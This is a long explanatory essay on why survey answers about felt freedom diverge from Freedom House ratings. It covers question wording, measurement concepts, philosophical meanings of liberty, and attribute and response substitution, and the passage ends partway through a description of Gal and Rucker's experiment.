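# Measuring Whether People Feel Free, and Why Survey Answers May Report Satisfaction Instead

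## What surveys ask about freedom, and why the answers puzzle

Since the early 1980s, survey organisations have asked members of the public how free they are to run their own lives. Each respondent answers a single question by choosing from a few fixed options, and the organisation combines thousands of responses into one figure per country. Economists and psychologists use these figures to rank countries and to explain why some people, and some nations, are happier than others. Other analysts rate how free each country is by scoring its elections, courts, press and right to protest, without asking the public how free they feel. The two kinds of figure often conflict, which raises the question of what people are reporting when they answer a survey question about freedom.

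Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports the share of adults in each country who are satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do in life. The median across 138 countries was 82% in 2025, up from 71% two decades earlier. It fell to 65% in 2008, as the financial crisis began, and has stayed near 80% since 2017. Changes in the list of countries can hardly explain the rise, because 54 of the 108 countries surveyed in both 2006 and 2025 gained ten points or more, and only eight lost that much.

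Freedom fell over the same two decades, according to *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the yearly rating of political rights and civil liberties by the American organisation Freedom House. It scores 195 countries and 13 territories from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators, for a total of up to 100. In 2025 scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35, the twentieth year in a row in which more countries declined than improved. According to Freedom House's press release, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 21% of the world's people now live in countries rated Free, down from 46% two decades ago. Most of that drop comes from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people and was moved from Free to Partly Free in the ratings for 2020, so the count of countries is probably the better sign of a general decline.

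Single countries are odder than the averages. Greece does well on outside ratings of freedom, yet only 48% of Greeks told Gallup that they were satisfied with theirs, 22 points fewer than in 2006 and the steepest fall anywhere. In Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, all with very low ratings, more than 90% were satisfied. The largest gains since 2006 are all in formerly communist Europe and the Caucasus, led by Kosovo (up 54 points) and Albania (up 42). Serbia is up 38 points and Georgia 34, and Freedom House took 3 and 4 points from those two in 2025 alone, after their governments turned on protesters. (One bad year doesn't cancel two decades, so this is a tension and not a contradiction.)

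The two measures sometimes agree. Satisfaction in the United States fell by 16 points between 2006 and 2025, and its Freedom House score fell from 93 to 81 between 2005 and 2025. The Nordic countries are high on both. Gallup describes the association across countries as loose, which seems fair. The answers are somewhat related to political freedom, but guessing a country's rating from them would often give a badly wrong result.

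### The three main questions

The oldest of the three questions comes from the World Values Survey (2021), an international academic project that has run in waves since 1981. In the sixth wave, from 2010 to 2014, interviewers first told respondents that some people "feel they have completely free choice and control over their lives", while others "feel that what they do has no real effect on what happens to them". They then asked respondents to rate how much "freedom of choice and control" they felt they had over "the way your life turns out", on a scale from 1 ("no choice at all") to 10 ("a great deal of choice").

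The question asks about both choice and control, but a person can have one without the other. A shopkeeper may be free to choose every item in the window and have no control over whether the town's factory closes and customers leave. The question's opening contrast is mostly about control (whether what one does has any effect), while the labels at the two ends of the scale mention only choice. The labels have also varied. For Iraq in 2018, the seventh-wave entry of the World Values Survey (2023) has "none at all" and "a great deal", which mention neither choice nor control, and the question had the same labels in earlier waves.

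Most respondents place themselves in the upper half of the scale. Of the 88,117 people with a recorded answer in the sixth wave, 76% chose 6 or higher, and 18% chose the highest score. In Iraq, 70% of 1,200 respondents chose 6 or higher. These figures are unweighted, so they are not estimates for whole populations, but they give an idea of how people use the scale.

Gallup's question is shorter. According to the catalogue entry for Gallup (2019), interviewers for the 2005 to 2012 World Poll began with the words "In [country]" and asked whether respondents were satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose "what you do with your life". Respondents could choose "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", and interviewers could also record "don't know" or a refusal. In the file for those years, 68% of answers were "satisfied", 27.6% "dissatisfied", 4% "don't know" and 0.4% refusals.

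Because the question allows only two answers, a person who is mildly content counts the same as one who is delighted, and a country's result can move by many points when a large group near the middle shifts only slightly. The opening words also direct attention to the country, while the rest of the sentence is about the respondent's own life, so a person who is angry at the government but happy with their job has to decide which to base their answer on.

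The third question asks respondents how strongly they agree or disagree with the statement "I feel I am free to decide for myself how to live my life." It is item D16 in the questionnaire for Round 6 of the European Social Survey (2023), whose fieldwork began in 2012, and the five answers run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The survey had asked the question once before, in Round 3 in 2006. The variable list for that round (European Social Survey, 2021) includes "Free to decide how to live my life" under the code dclvlf, and FORS's *European Social Survey in Switzerland* (2019) gives D16 the same code. The wellbeing module that contained the question in both rounds is back in the 2025 questionnaire for Round 12, and the European Social Survey (2026) lists autonomy among the module's subjects.

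The 2012 questionnaire later includes statements about whether the media and opposition parties are "free to" criticise the government, and a footnote for translators defines the phrase as "are allowed to". D16 has no such footnote, so the translator and the respondent have to decide whether "free to decide" means that nobody forbids it or that one has the money and the nerve to do it. The French version used in Switzerland begins "Je me sens libre" ("I feel free"), which is arguably closer to describing a feeling than "I feel I am free", where "feel" can simply mean "think".

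The question's position in the interview could also affect answers. Just before D16, the interviewer asks eleven questions about how often in the past week the respondent felt depressed, happy, lonely, sad, calm and so on. Someone who has just recalled a miserable week may still be in that mood when answering D16.

The three surveys have people judge different things. World Values Survey respondents rate an amount, European Social Survey respondents agree or disagree with a claim about themselves, and only Gallup's respondents say whether they are satisfied with their freedom. A woman who grew up on a farm might never have had a realistic chance of doing anything else, and never wanted one. She might honestly give herself a 4 out of 10 for choice, agree that she decides for herself how to live, and tell Gallup that she is satisfied. Satisfaction depends on how much freedom a person wants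 as well as how much they have, so the percentage of people who are satisfied can't be treated as the percentage who feel free.

Gallup's own report describes its biggest gains as increases in "perceived freedom" and contrasts being free with "feeling free", though Gallup didn't ask respondents how free they felt.

### Item, construct, reliability, validity, correlation

Survey researchers call a single question and its answer scale an item. When a nurse asks a patient to rate their pain from 0 to 10, the request and the eleven numbers make up one item.

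A construct is what a researcher wants to measure with an item, and usually nobody can observe it directly. In a driving test, for example, the construct is whether the learner can drive safely alone, and the examiner judges this by watching the learner park and pull out at a junction.

Researchers have used the same World Values Survey question to measure several constructs. Pitlik, Redín and Rode (2015), in *Economic Freedom, Individual Perceptions of Life Control, and Life Satisfaction*, call it "life control". They treat it as a brief substitute for the Rotter scale, a longer psychological test of whether people attribute what happens to them to their own actions or to luck and fate. Ronald Inglehart and his co-authors called it a "sense of free choice", according to the World Database of Happiness, a Dutch archive of happiness research. The economist Paolo Verme called it "freedom and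 control" in an analysis of 267,870 respondents from 74 countries (World Database of Happiness, *Study Verme (2008)*). A reader who meets one article on how control makes people happy and another on how free choice does may take them for two findings, when both rest on answers to the same question.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when nothing has changed. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight each time someone steps on it three times in a minute. One source of unreliability in a national percentage is chance in who gets interviewed. *A Debate on the Strengths, Limitations, Uses and Misuses*, by Rausch, Haidt and colleagues, includes an exchange with the economist David Blanchflower in which Gallup's researchers say the World Poll conducts roughly 1,000 interviews per country in each wave. In a simple random sample of that size, a percentage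 near 50 falls within about three points of the true figure nineteen times out of twenty. The margin is somewhat wider for real samples, but chance in sampling still can't explain the gap of more than forty points between Greece and Cambodia.

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct and not something else. If two teachers mark history essays by the neatness of the handwriting, they may agree on every mark. The marks would then be reliable, but still a poor guide to who knows history. Researchers can check reliability fairly easily by measuring again. Validity is harder to check because they can't observe the construct directly and have to argue from indirect evidence.

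A correlation, one common piece of such evidence, is a number between −1 and +1 for how closely two measurements go together. Researchers calculate it by taking each person's (or country's) distance from the average on both measurements, expressing each distance in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), multiplying the two distances together, and averaging the products. Height and shoe size have a high positive correlation among adults because tall people usually have big feet. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation.

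Whether a correlation counts as high depends on what is being compared. Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder from 0 to 10, and the World Values Survey asks them to rate their satisfaction with life. Most researchers treat the two as measures of nearly the same thing, and Gallup's researchers (Rausch and colleagues) report a correlation of 0.59 between them for 2017 to 2022. The square of that is about 0.35, so each measure accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. Two differently worded questions about freedom are unlikely to correlate much more strongly.

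Noise also pulls correlations down. In the same exchange, two Gallup surveys of wellbeing across American states correlate at 0.30 when every state counts equally, and at 0.45 when states with more interviews count for more. A weak correlation alone is therefore not enough to tell whether two items measure different constructs or measure the same construct badly.

Among 426 Americans who put themselves at 3 or lower on the ladder between 2015 and 2023, 206 said they had experienced enjoyment the day before. Blanchflower reads this as a contradiction in the data, and it might be one. But someone whose life has gone badly can still enjoy a day, so the two questions may both be working and measuring different things. The gap between Gallup's freedom figures and Freedom House's can be read in the same two ways.

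### What could explain the gap

One explanation Gallup offers is that its question is about personal, day-to-day freedom, while Freedom House rates political rights and institutions. This must be part of the answer, since a Vietnamese engineer may choose her job, her husband and her city without ever having voted in a contested election. Gallup also suggests that people in highly restricted countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied, which could help explain the answers in Cambodia or Bahrain but not those in Greece.

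Financial hardship is the explanation that best fits Greece. Countries where many people find it hard to get by on their income tend to have low satisfaction with freedom, and Gallup comments that freedom to choose means little to those who can't afford the choices. Money may matter because it widens the range of things a person could do. But people with money troubles may also be unhappy in general and give gloomy answers to whatever the interviewer asks. Gallup also observes that satisfaction with freedom and satisfaction with life rose together in formerly communist Europe. It takes this as consistent with the *World Happiness Report*, in which freedom is one of six main drivers of wellbeing. The pattern is equally consistent with people answering both questions according to how satisfied they are with life.

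The word "satisfied" in Gallup's question can't fully explain the puzzle, because the same puzzle appears in the World Values Survey, whose question doesn't contain the word. In the country averages for 1999 to 2013 that Pitlik and colleagues compiled, Kuwait scores 8.0 out of 10, level with the United States, and Qatar scores 7.9. Democracies average 7.0 and autocracies 6.5, a small difference in the expected direction. Morocco scores 2.9 and Egypt 2.7, so far below nearly every other country that we would want to know how interviewers there presented the scale before concluding anything about how free people there feel.

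That leaves four possible explanations, and more than one may hold in the same country. People may mean different things by freedom, so that one respondent thinks of the police and another of the household budget. They may answer a different question from the one asked, such as how content they are with life in general. They may judge by different standards, so that the same degree of freedom would disappoint someone in Athens and please someone in Phnom Penh. Or they may be afraid to answer frankly because the interviewer could be working for the government.

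## Being free, feeling free and being satisfied

Four meanings of "free" matter for surveys: absence of interference, option freedom, control and autonomy. A respondent can use the word correctly whether it makes them think of the police or of the household budget.

### What a respondent may mean by "free"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who turns left at a fork and then right at a crossroads. She looks completely free, because there is no traffic or roadblock and nobody is telling her where to go. But she is a smoker hurrying to the tobacconist before it closes. She would love to be rid of the craving, and she knows the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. Isaiah Berlin, the British philosopher whose 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* set the terms of the modern debate, would have said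 that she has negative liberty, because nobody is in her way, but lacks positive liberty, because she isn't in charge of herself.

Those two labels are too broad for reading a survey. The narrowest meaning is absence of interference, which means that no other person stops someone from acting or threatens to. Option freedom is the range of things a person could do. Interference reduces it, but so do poverty, illness and distance. A widow in a mountain village with no bus, clinic or employer might go all year without anyone interfering with her and still have very little she could do.

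A person has control to the degree that their choices affect what happens to them. A job applicant who can apply to two hundred firms has plenty of choice, but if every firm hires only the owner's relatives, it makes no difference which ones she picks.

Autonomy is acting from motives one accepts as one's own and not from pressure. The smoker lacks it because she acts on a craving she rejects. The philosopher John Christman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, judges autonomy by how people came to have their desires. On his view, a woman who follows strict religious rules, whatever they require of her, is autonomous if she knew of other reasonable ways to live and weighed them up, but not if her family made her conform through indoctrination or deceit.

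The World Values Survey's single rating for choice and control can hide large differences between people. Suppose a student would give herself 9 for choice, because her parents let her study anything she likes, but 3 for control, because graduates in her town can't find work whatever they study. A farmer would give himself 6 for both. If the student averages her two ratings, they both answer 6, and no later analysis can separate them. She might instead answer only the half of the question she noticed. *'Freedom From' and 'Freedom To' across countries*, an unsigned preprint, uses the question to measure "freedom to", meaning the ability to choose and to direct one's own life. It also reports Verme's view that the question measures both freedom and what psychologists call locus of control, which the Rotter scale measures.

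A respondent could even take "free" to refer to free will, the question of whether people could ever have acted differently, given the laws of nature and everything that had happened before. Philosophers mostly treat this as a separate debate from that about liberty. Psychologists measure belief in free will with statements such as "I have complete free will". Feltz, Cokely and Tanner (2021), in *The free will and punishment scale*, gave 221 people in the United States the items from five existing questionnaires on free will, responsibility and punishment. Subscales on similar subjects correlated strongly across questionnaires, and one group of items about free will accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers, more than any other group.

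Feltz and colleagues did not compare belief in free will with felt freedom, but a person can clearly have one without the other. A prisoner in solitary confinement may be certain that human beings have free will, and a physicist who thinks the laws of nature determined her choice of holiday long ago may feel perfectly free when she books it. But the wordings are uncomfortably similar, since "complete free will" sounds a lot like the World Values Survey's "completely free choice". One of the five questionnaires also has a subscale for fatalism, and the lower extreme in the World Values Survey's introduction is more or less what a fatalist believes. A convinced fatalist might therefore choose a low number however many options she has.

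### What people count when they compare freedom

There is little evidence on which meaning ordinary people use, and some of the best comes from a study of hypothetical hospital choices. For *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, who are identical in all respects and who each need a minor operation and four days in hospital to recover. Each man's insurance plan lets him choose from a different set of hospitals. The surgery is equally good at every hospital, but an independent agency has rated each one from 1% to 100% for its staff, excluding doctors, and for its comfort.

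In one comparison, Mr. Green can go only to hospital A, with 80% for staff and 75% for comfort. Mr. Yellow can go to hospital A or hospital B, which has 71% for staff and 89% for comfort. Participants saw fifteen such comparisons and said for each one which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered.

A person can compare two menus in many ways. They may count the options, or look only at the best one, which is how economists usually value a menu. Or they may consider how many reasonable tastes the menu would suit, so that a good apple and a good orange both add something and a rotten apple adds nothing. Ferreira and colleagues drew up 23 such rules, each implying a particular pattern of fifteen answers. They assumed that each participant follows one rule most of the time and otherwise answers at random, then worked out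 which rule best fitted each participant's answers.

When judging freedom, 68% of participants followed a rule that puts the number of options first, and 38% followed the plain count. Only 11% judged by the best option, and 3% by the range of reasonable tastes. Judgements of which plan was better were much more mixed, and the rules fitted them less well. Here 37% judged by the best option, 16% by the range of reasonable tastes and 16% by the number of options.

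In the raw answers, judgements of freedom and of plan quality sometimes differed widely. When the researchers added a very poor hospital (20% for staff, 30% for comfort) to a menu of two decent ones, 55% of participants said the longer menu gave more freedom, but only 25% said it made a better plan, and 28% said it made a worse one. When one man had three mediocre hospitals and the other had a single excellent one, 68.5% said the man with three had more freedom, and 72.5% said the man with one had the better plan.

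Most people can tell being freer from being better off, at least when they are judging two strangers and see both questions on one screen. The pattern held in every country. After adjusting for differences between the samples, the share who put the number of options first ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal. This is mild evidence against the idea that national answers differ because "freedom" means something different in each place. The evidence is limited because a choice of hospitals doesn't involve the police or the government, where meanings would probably differ most.

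A less reassuring result came from two comparisons in which each man had only one hospital, and so no choice, but one man's hospital was clearly better. In one comparison 40% of participants, and in the other 42%, said that the man with the better hospital had more freedom of choice. The economist Amartya Sen might have defended this answer, since he objected to measuring freedom by counting options because three awful options give a person less freedom than three wonderful ones. But participants' views of who was better off may also have influenced their answers about freedom, and we can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right. The order of the questions also mattered a little. Among participants who had to name the best hospital before judging freedom, 34% gave answers that matched a simple count of the options, compared with 42% of those who judged freedom first.

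Sen also held that freedom is worth having for itself, not only for what it leads to. To see whether people agree, Ferreira and colleagues looked for cases where a participant said that one menu gave more freedom and that its best hospital was no better than the other menu's best, but still said it was the better plan. On average, participants gave the first two answers in about seven of the fifteen comparisons, and in 48% of those cases they preferred the freer menu. Of the participants who gave those two answers in at least one comparison, 85% preferred the freer menu at least once.

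The 85% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers estimate that participants answered the question about the better plan at random about 30% of the time, and a random answer favours the freer menu one time in three. Carelessness alone would therefore produce the result in roughly 10% of cases, and at least once in seven tries for about half of the participants. The 48% is much better evidence because it is far above 10%. Even when participants thought that the freer menu's best hospital was worse, they preferred that menu 27% of the time. About half of those who thought the dreadful hospital added freedom but no better option also called the longer menu the better plan. They weren't just keeping their options open in case their tastes changed, or hoping for a hospital nearer home, since it is hard to see what use they would have for a dreadful hospital.

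People may feel differently about menus they choose from themselves. In a laboratory experiment published by Le Lec and Tarroux in 2020, participants valued a menu less than its best item alone, perhaps because they were afraid of choosing badly. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people think others should live, not what people want for themselves.

### Five hard cases

In an ordinary life, being free, feeling free, being satisfied with one's freedom and being satisfied with life may all go together. In the cases below, some of these are present without the others. "Being free" here means option freedom.

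| Case | Being free | Felt freedom | Satisfaction with freedom | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke's man in the locked room | Low | High | High | High that evening |
| Berlin's contented slave | Low | Low | High | High |
| Elster's fox, after giving up on the grapes | Low | High | High | Fairly high |
| A monk under chosen vows | High, as long as he can leave | High | High | Low in a bad year |
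| A citizen with full rights and heavy debts | Low, except in law | Low | Low | Can be high |

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke imagines that someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has been longing to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke argued that the man stays willingly but isn't at liberty to leave, so doing something willingly is different from being free. If we add that the man doesn't know about the lock, he will feel free and be mistaken. If he then tried the handle, he would feel less free, although he would be no less free than before, and he might remain quite satisfied if he still had no wish to leave.

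The contented slave wants only what his master allows, so nothing ever frustrates him. He need not be under any illusion. He knows that his master could sell him tomorrow, and if an interviewer asked him to rate his freedom he might say 1 out of 10 and then add, truthfully, that he is satisfied with it. (Other slaves in his position might come to feel free, which would put them closer to Locke's man.)

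The fox comes from a fable by Aesop that the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. The fox wants the grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they are sour. It changes its mind about the grapes, not its taste in fruit, but Elster used the fable for a wider pattern he called adaptive preference, in which people stop wanting something because they can't have it, by a process they neither direct nor notice. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less. The fox feels thwarted before it gives up, but afterwards it believes that it walked away by choice, so it feels both freer and more satisfied even though it still can't reach the grapes. Sen had a similar worry about people who have been poor or subordinate for a long time. They may learn to be pleased with very little, and anyone who goes by their contentment will underestimate what they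 lack.

A monk lets his abbot decide when he gets up, what he eats and when he may speak. A prisoner might have a similar timetable, but the monk asked for his, knew what he was giving up, and can leave. Sen made a comparable point that people who fast and people who starve both go without food, but only those who fast could eat. The monk's freedom to leave may shrink over the years, since a man of sixty with no savings and no trade has fewer options outside. His life satisfaction is a separate matter, since he might be lonely and full of doubts all winter and still say that he has as much freedom as he wants.

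The citizen in debt is allowed to vote, travel, sue and resign, but can't afford to do most of these things. Philosophers disagree about whether to call her unfree. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin asked, "What is freedom to those who cannot make use of it?", and accepted that hungry people need food before they need liberty. But he wouldn't count every kind of frustration as a lack of liberty, because the word would then mean too much or too little. In his usage, the debtor is free but poor. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, answered that lacking money is itself a way of being open to interference, because somebody will stop a person who tries to leave a shop with a jacket they can't pay for. The debtor's option freedom is low whichever of them is right. But two people with identical debts could honestly give very different survey answers if one uses "freedom" as Berlin does and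 the other as Cohen does. And if the debtor is happily married and dotes on her children, she may be dissatisfied with her freedom but satisfied with her life.

Whole countries can look like these cases. In *'Freedom From' and 'Freedom To' across countries*, countries' average answers to the World Values Survey question correlate at only 0.29 with an index of freedom from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think-tank. The index covers safety, movement, expression and relationships. Iranians rated their freedom at 6.85 out of 10 on average and the Japanese at 5.94, although the index gives Iran 3.6 and Japan 9.2. The preprint treats this as the difference between being free and feeling free, but warns that people may understand the question differently in different languages. It also argues that Latin Americans must feel very free, because they are happier than their incomes predict and freedom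 strongly predicts happiness. This argument is harder to accept, because it infers felt freedom from happiness and so cannot show whether the two are different.

### Could people become freer by wanting less?

The slave and the fox have both, in a sense, got rid of their frustration. Berlin denied that this made anyone freer. He set out his reasons in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), partly to correct himself, since the original lecture had at one point described liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. Premise by premise, the argument runs like this:

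1. Suppose that freedom is the absence of frustrated desire.
2. Frustration takes both a desire and an obstacle, so a person can end it by getting rid of either.
3. A prisoner who stops wanting to leave therefore becomes freer, just as he would if the jailer unlocked the door. A jailer could even free his prisoners by drugging them until they liked their cells.
4. That is absurd. The door is still locked, and the contented prisoner is no freer than he was.
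5. So freedom is not the absence of frustrated desire.

The steps follow from one another, so anyone who wants to keep the definition has to deny that the result is absurd, as some people have. Stoics, ascetics and Buddhist sages taught that people who give up their desires escape whatever could thwart them. Berlin compared this to dealing with a wounded leg by cutting it off. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, reads him as saying that such renunciation is a kind of sour grapes, which gives people freedom only in a metaphorical sense. A slave with no hope of escape might understandably settle for that. But by the same reasoning, a prisoner brainwashed out of wanting to leave would also be free. A Stoic who thinks that the sage is free and the prisoner isn't has to point to some difference other than frustration, since neither is frustrated. That difference is presumably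 how each of them lost the desire, which is a question of autonomy.

A better objection is that Berlin showed only that freedom can't consist entirely in how desires and obstacles match up, not that a person's desires are irrelevant to how free they are. It is hard to see how anyone could measure option freedom without considering desires. A believer loses more when the road to the only mosque in town is closed than when the road to a car park is closed. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made this point in 1979 by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had far fewer traffic lights. If freedom were measured by how many times a day people had to stop, Albania might have been the freer country. Berlin himself said, in a passage that Spisiak quotes, that freedom depends on how many doors are open, how open they are, and their "relative importance in my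 life". But if importance depends on what a person cares about, then a slave who cares about nothing beyond the estate has lost only unimportant doors, which leads back to the absurd conclusion Berlin wanted to avoid.

One reply is to weigh options by what people might want, whether or not they want it now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of negative liberty tend to say that people are free if nobody prevents them from doing whatever they might desire to do. A slave might well want to leave, so a locked gate limits their freedom even if they don't want to leave now. But somebody has to decide which possible wants to include, and hardly any of the participants in *Freedom counts* used this approach when they compared menus for freedom.

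Elster proposed counting only some of people's actual wants. If a person is free to do something, is also free not to do it, and wants to do it, then necessity can't have produced the want. The believer who could have stayed at home passes this test, so her attachment to the mosque makes the road to it important. The slave's indifference to the world outside fails because he formed it when he had no alternative, so it can't justify ignoring the doors that his master closed. This seems a good answer to the objection, but it makes measurement harder. Survey researchers would need to know how respondents came to want what they want, and they can't learn that from a single question.

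### Having, wanting and the gap between them

Some simple numbers show how badly satisfaction can mislead as a guide to freedom. Score what a person has and what they want on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that satisfaction is 10 minus the shortfall:

satisfaction = 10 − (want − have), or 10 if a person has at least as much as they want

Ana has options worth 8 and wants 9, so her satisfaction is 10 − 1 = 9. Ben has options worth 3 and wants 3, so his is 10. Ben is more satisfied with his freedom than Ana is with hers, although she has more than twice as much. If Ana wanted only 7, her satisfaction would rise to 10, but her options would still be worth 8.

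The exact formula doesn't matter much. If satisfaction were what people have minus what they want, Ana would go from −1 to +1 and overtake Ben, instead of drawing level with him. Her satisfaction rises under either formula, even though her freedom hasn't changed.

Gallup's two-answer format can magnify such a change. If one country were full of Anas and another full of Bens, and people said "satisfied" only when they had all the freedom they wanted, a survey would find 0% of the Anas and 100% of the Bens satisfied. If every Ana then lowered the amount of freedom she wanted to 7, the satisfied share of her country would jump from 0% to 100%, although nothing else there had changed. Real figures move less because people differ and don't all change their minds at once, but they can still move when people's wants change.

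Reform can have the opposite effect. Suppose that Ben's government stops telling people where to live and what to study, and his options double from 3 to 6. He also begins to see how people live elsewhere, and his want rises from 3 to 8. His satisfaction falls from 10 to 8.

Most people don't know exactly what their options are, so they compare what they want with what they think they have. Felt freedom therefore replaces option freedom in the formula. If Ana has never heard of the scholarships she could win, she may rate her options at only 6. If she wants 9, her satisfaction is then 7. A researcher who hears "7" can't tell whether she has few options, doesn't know about the ones she has, or wants a lot. A 10 is even less informative, since it shows only that she wants no more freedom than she thinks she has.

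The numbers also don't show why Ana's want fell. She may have thought about her life and decided that 7 is plenty. Or employers may have turned her down so many times that she stopped hoping. One clue, which Elster suggested, is what happens when things get easier. If new employers arrive and her old ambitions come straight back, she had probably adapted to having no chance. If they don't, she may really have changed her mind. (What people expect can also change how they use the 0 to 10 scale, which is a different problem.)

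In principle, the World Values Survey avoids these problems because respondents rate how much freedom they have. The contented slave should answer 1 and Ben should answer 3, but they will do so only if they ignore how they feel about that amount.

### Can anyone be wrong about how free they feel?

Locke's man is wrong about how free he is, but it would be odd to tell him that he is wrong about how free he feels. Similarly, a scan may show a patient that she is wrong about why her knee hurts, but it can't show her that it doesn't hurt. If we grant people the same authority over how free they feel, a low Freedom House score for their country is no reason to doubt that they feel free.

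This authority is limited. When "feel" means "think", as in "I feel the buses are getting worse", the speaker can be wrong. An Iranian who says she feels free to choose her work has told us what she believes about her options, and an employment lawyer might know those options better than she does.

Even if people are the authority on their own feelings, they may not report them accurately. A nurse might feel hemmed in at work and free at home, and hardly ever think about her life as a whole. When an interviewer asks her the World Values Survey question, she may have no overall feeling ready to report, so she has to put an answer together in a few seconds. She decides roughly what "freedom" covers, thinks of an example or two, weighs them and picks a number. She could go wrong at any of these steps without being mistaken about a single feeling. If she has just had a row with the ward manager,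 she may forget about home and say 3. Or she may take the question to be about whether her life has turned out well. If it has, she might say 8 even though she feels hemmed in most days, and nobody could tell from her answer that she feels this way.

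## How a respondent comes to answer a different question

If the nurse says 8, her satisfaction with her life could have influenced her answer at any of several points in the interview. She didn't necessarily make a mistake, since some people answer this way on purpose.

### Four steps to a number

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps, based largely on the work of the psychologist Roger Tourangeau. The respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement, and fits that judgement to the available answers. Real respondents don't always follow these steps in order, and a bored one may skip a step.

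The problem can start with how a respondent understands the question. The World Values Survey question is about how much freedom of choice and control the nurse feels she has over "the way your life turns out". People say a cake turned out well or a son turned out badly, so the closing words suggest results. If she remembers the end of the sentence better than the middle, she may think the interviewer wants to know how her life has gone. The question's introduction can add to the confusion because it mentions people who feel that nothing they do has any effect, and they sound miserable as well as powerless.

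Even a respondent who understands the question perfectly would have to go back over years of decisions about work, money, home and family to answer it, and she has only a few seconds. What she remembers will depend on what is already on her mind. *The context paradox in attitude surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote down three pleasant or three unpleasant events from their present lives. Later, under a different pretext, they rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life as a whole. Those who had written about pleasant events gave higher ratings. A contented nurse might likewise remember the flat she chose and the man she married, and forget that only one hospital within reach was hiring.

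Next she has to judge how free she is overall. She chose her husband but can't choose her shifts, and there is no common scale for weighing the two. She can much more easily sense that her life is generally fine, and she can use that feeling to decide whether to give a high or low rating. If she relies on it, she will report her satisfaction even though she understood the question and remembered the right things.

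Finally she picks a number, and she may knowingly give one that isn't her honest estimate. She may privately think her freedom is middling but say 8, because a 5 looks like a poor mark and she doesn't want to run down a life she likes. On a worse day she might say 3, because she wants somebody to hear about the ward.

### When the wording asks for satisfaction

Gallup asks people how satisfied they are with their freedom, so they can report satisfaction without answering a different question. But they still have to work out how satisfied they are with their freedom, and they may instead report how satisfied they are with life. A Gallup answer can therefore be two steps removed from how free someone feels, because the question asks about satisfaction and the respondent may answer about life as a whole.

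### Attribute substitution, when the respondent doesn't notice

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick gave the unnoticed kind of switch its name in 2002. In attribute substitution, a person sets out to assess one property of something, assesses another property that comes to mind more readily, and gives the result as an answer to the original question. Kahneman and Frederick expected this under three conditions:

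- The property in question is hard to get at. Nobody needs a substitute to say when their birthday is or whether they feel thirsty.
- A related property is easy to get at, because people evaluate it automatically or because something has just brought it to mind.
- The person's slower, more careful thinking doesn't catch the switch and correct it.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published the best-known demonstration in 1973. They wrote a character sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who is intelligent and orderly but rather dull, with little sympathy for other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. This group had been told that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful value, so they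 should have based their rankings mostly on how many students each field had. A third group estimated those numbers.

The average rankings for likelihood and for resemblance correlated at 0.98. The likelihood rankings correlated at −0.63 with the estimated size of the fields, the reverse of what good statistical reasoning would produce. Participants who were trying to judge likelihood seem to have judged resemblance instead.

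This design is hard to apply to questions about freedom. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the smaller fields, and they knew which statistics a good answer should use. A researcher who asks one group how free they feel and another how satisfied they are has no such standard. The two sets of answers might agree because people answer one question in place of the other, or because feeling free makes people satisfied.

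Respondents could easily substitute how much they like something for the judgment they were asked to make, because people immediately like or dislike almost anything. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and her colleagues found that people who think a technology has large benefits tend to think it has low risks, especially when they have to answer quickly. In reality, risks and benefits more often rise together. People apparently use one feeling to answer both questions. Survey respondents are also somewhat rushed, with an interviewer waiting and perhaps a hundred questions left.

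People may be partly aware of the switch. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, as if the bat simply cost a dollar. The right answer is five cents. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé concluded in 2013 that people who make this mistake are sensitive to the substitution. In their experiment, people were less sure of the wrong answer than of their answer to a version without the trap. Machalani, Gallant and colleagues set out to check this finding by repeating the experiment in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*. The nurse might have a similar faint doubt when she says 8, but she can't test her answer with simple addition, as someone solving the puzzle can.

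### Response substitution, when the respondent wants to say something else

A respondent who understands a question may still use it to express a different opinion. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker named this "response substitution" in 2011 and tested it in three experiments. *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012), an article in their business school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, summarises the experiments.

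In one experiment, participants read about two women who had each spent $250 on a fondue dinner for friends. Jane took her friends to a restaurant, while Anne bought a fondue set and never used it again. Participants thought only Anne was wasteful. They rated her as less intelligent than Jane when they had to rate intelligence before wastefulness, but rated her intelligence higher when they could rate wastefulness first.

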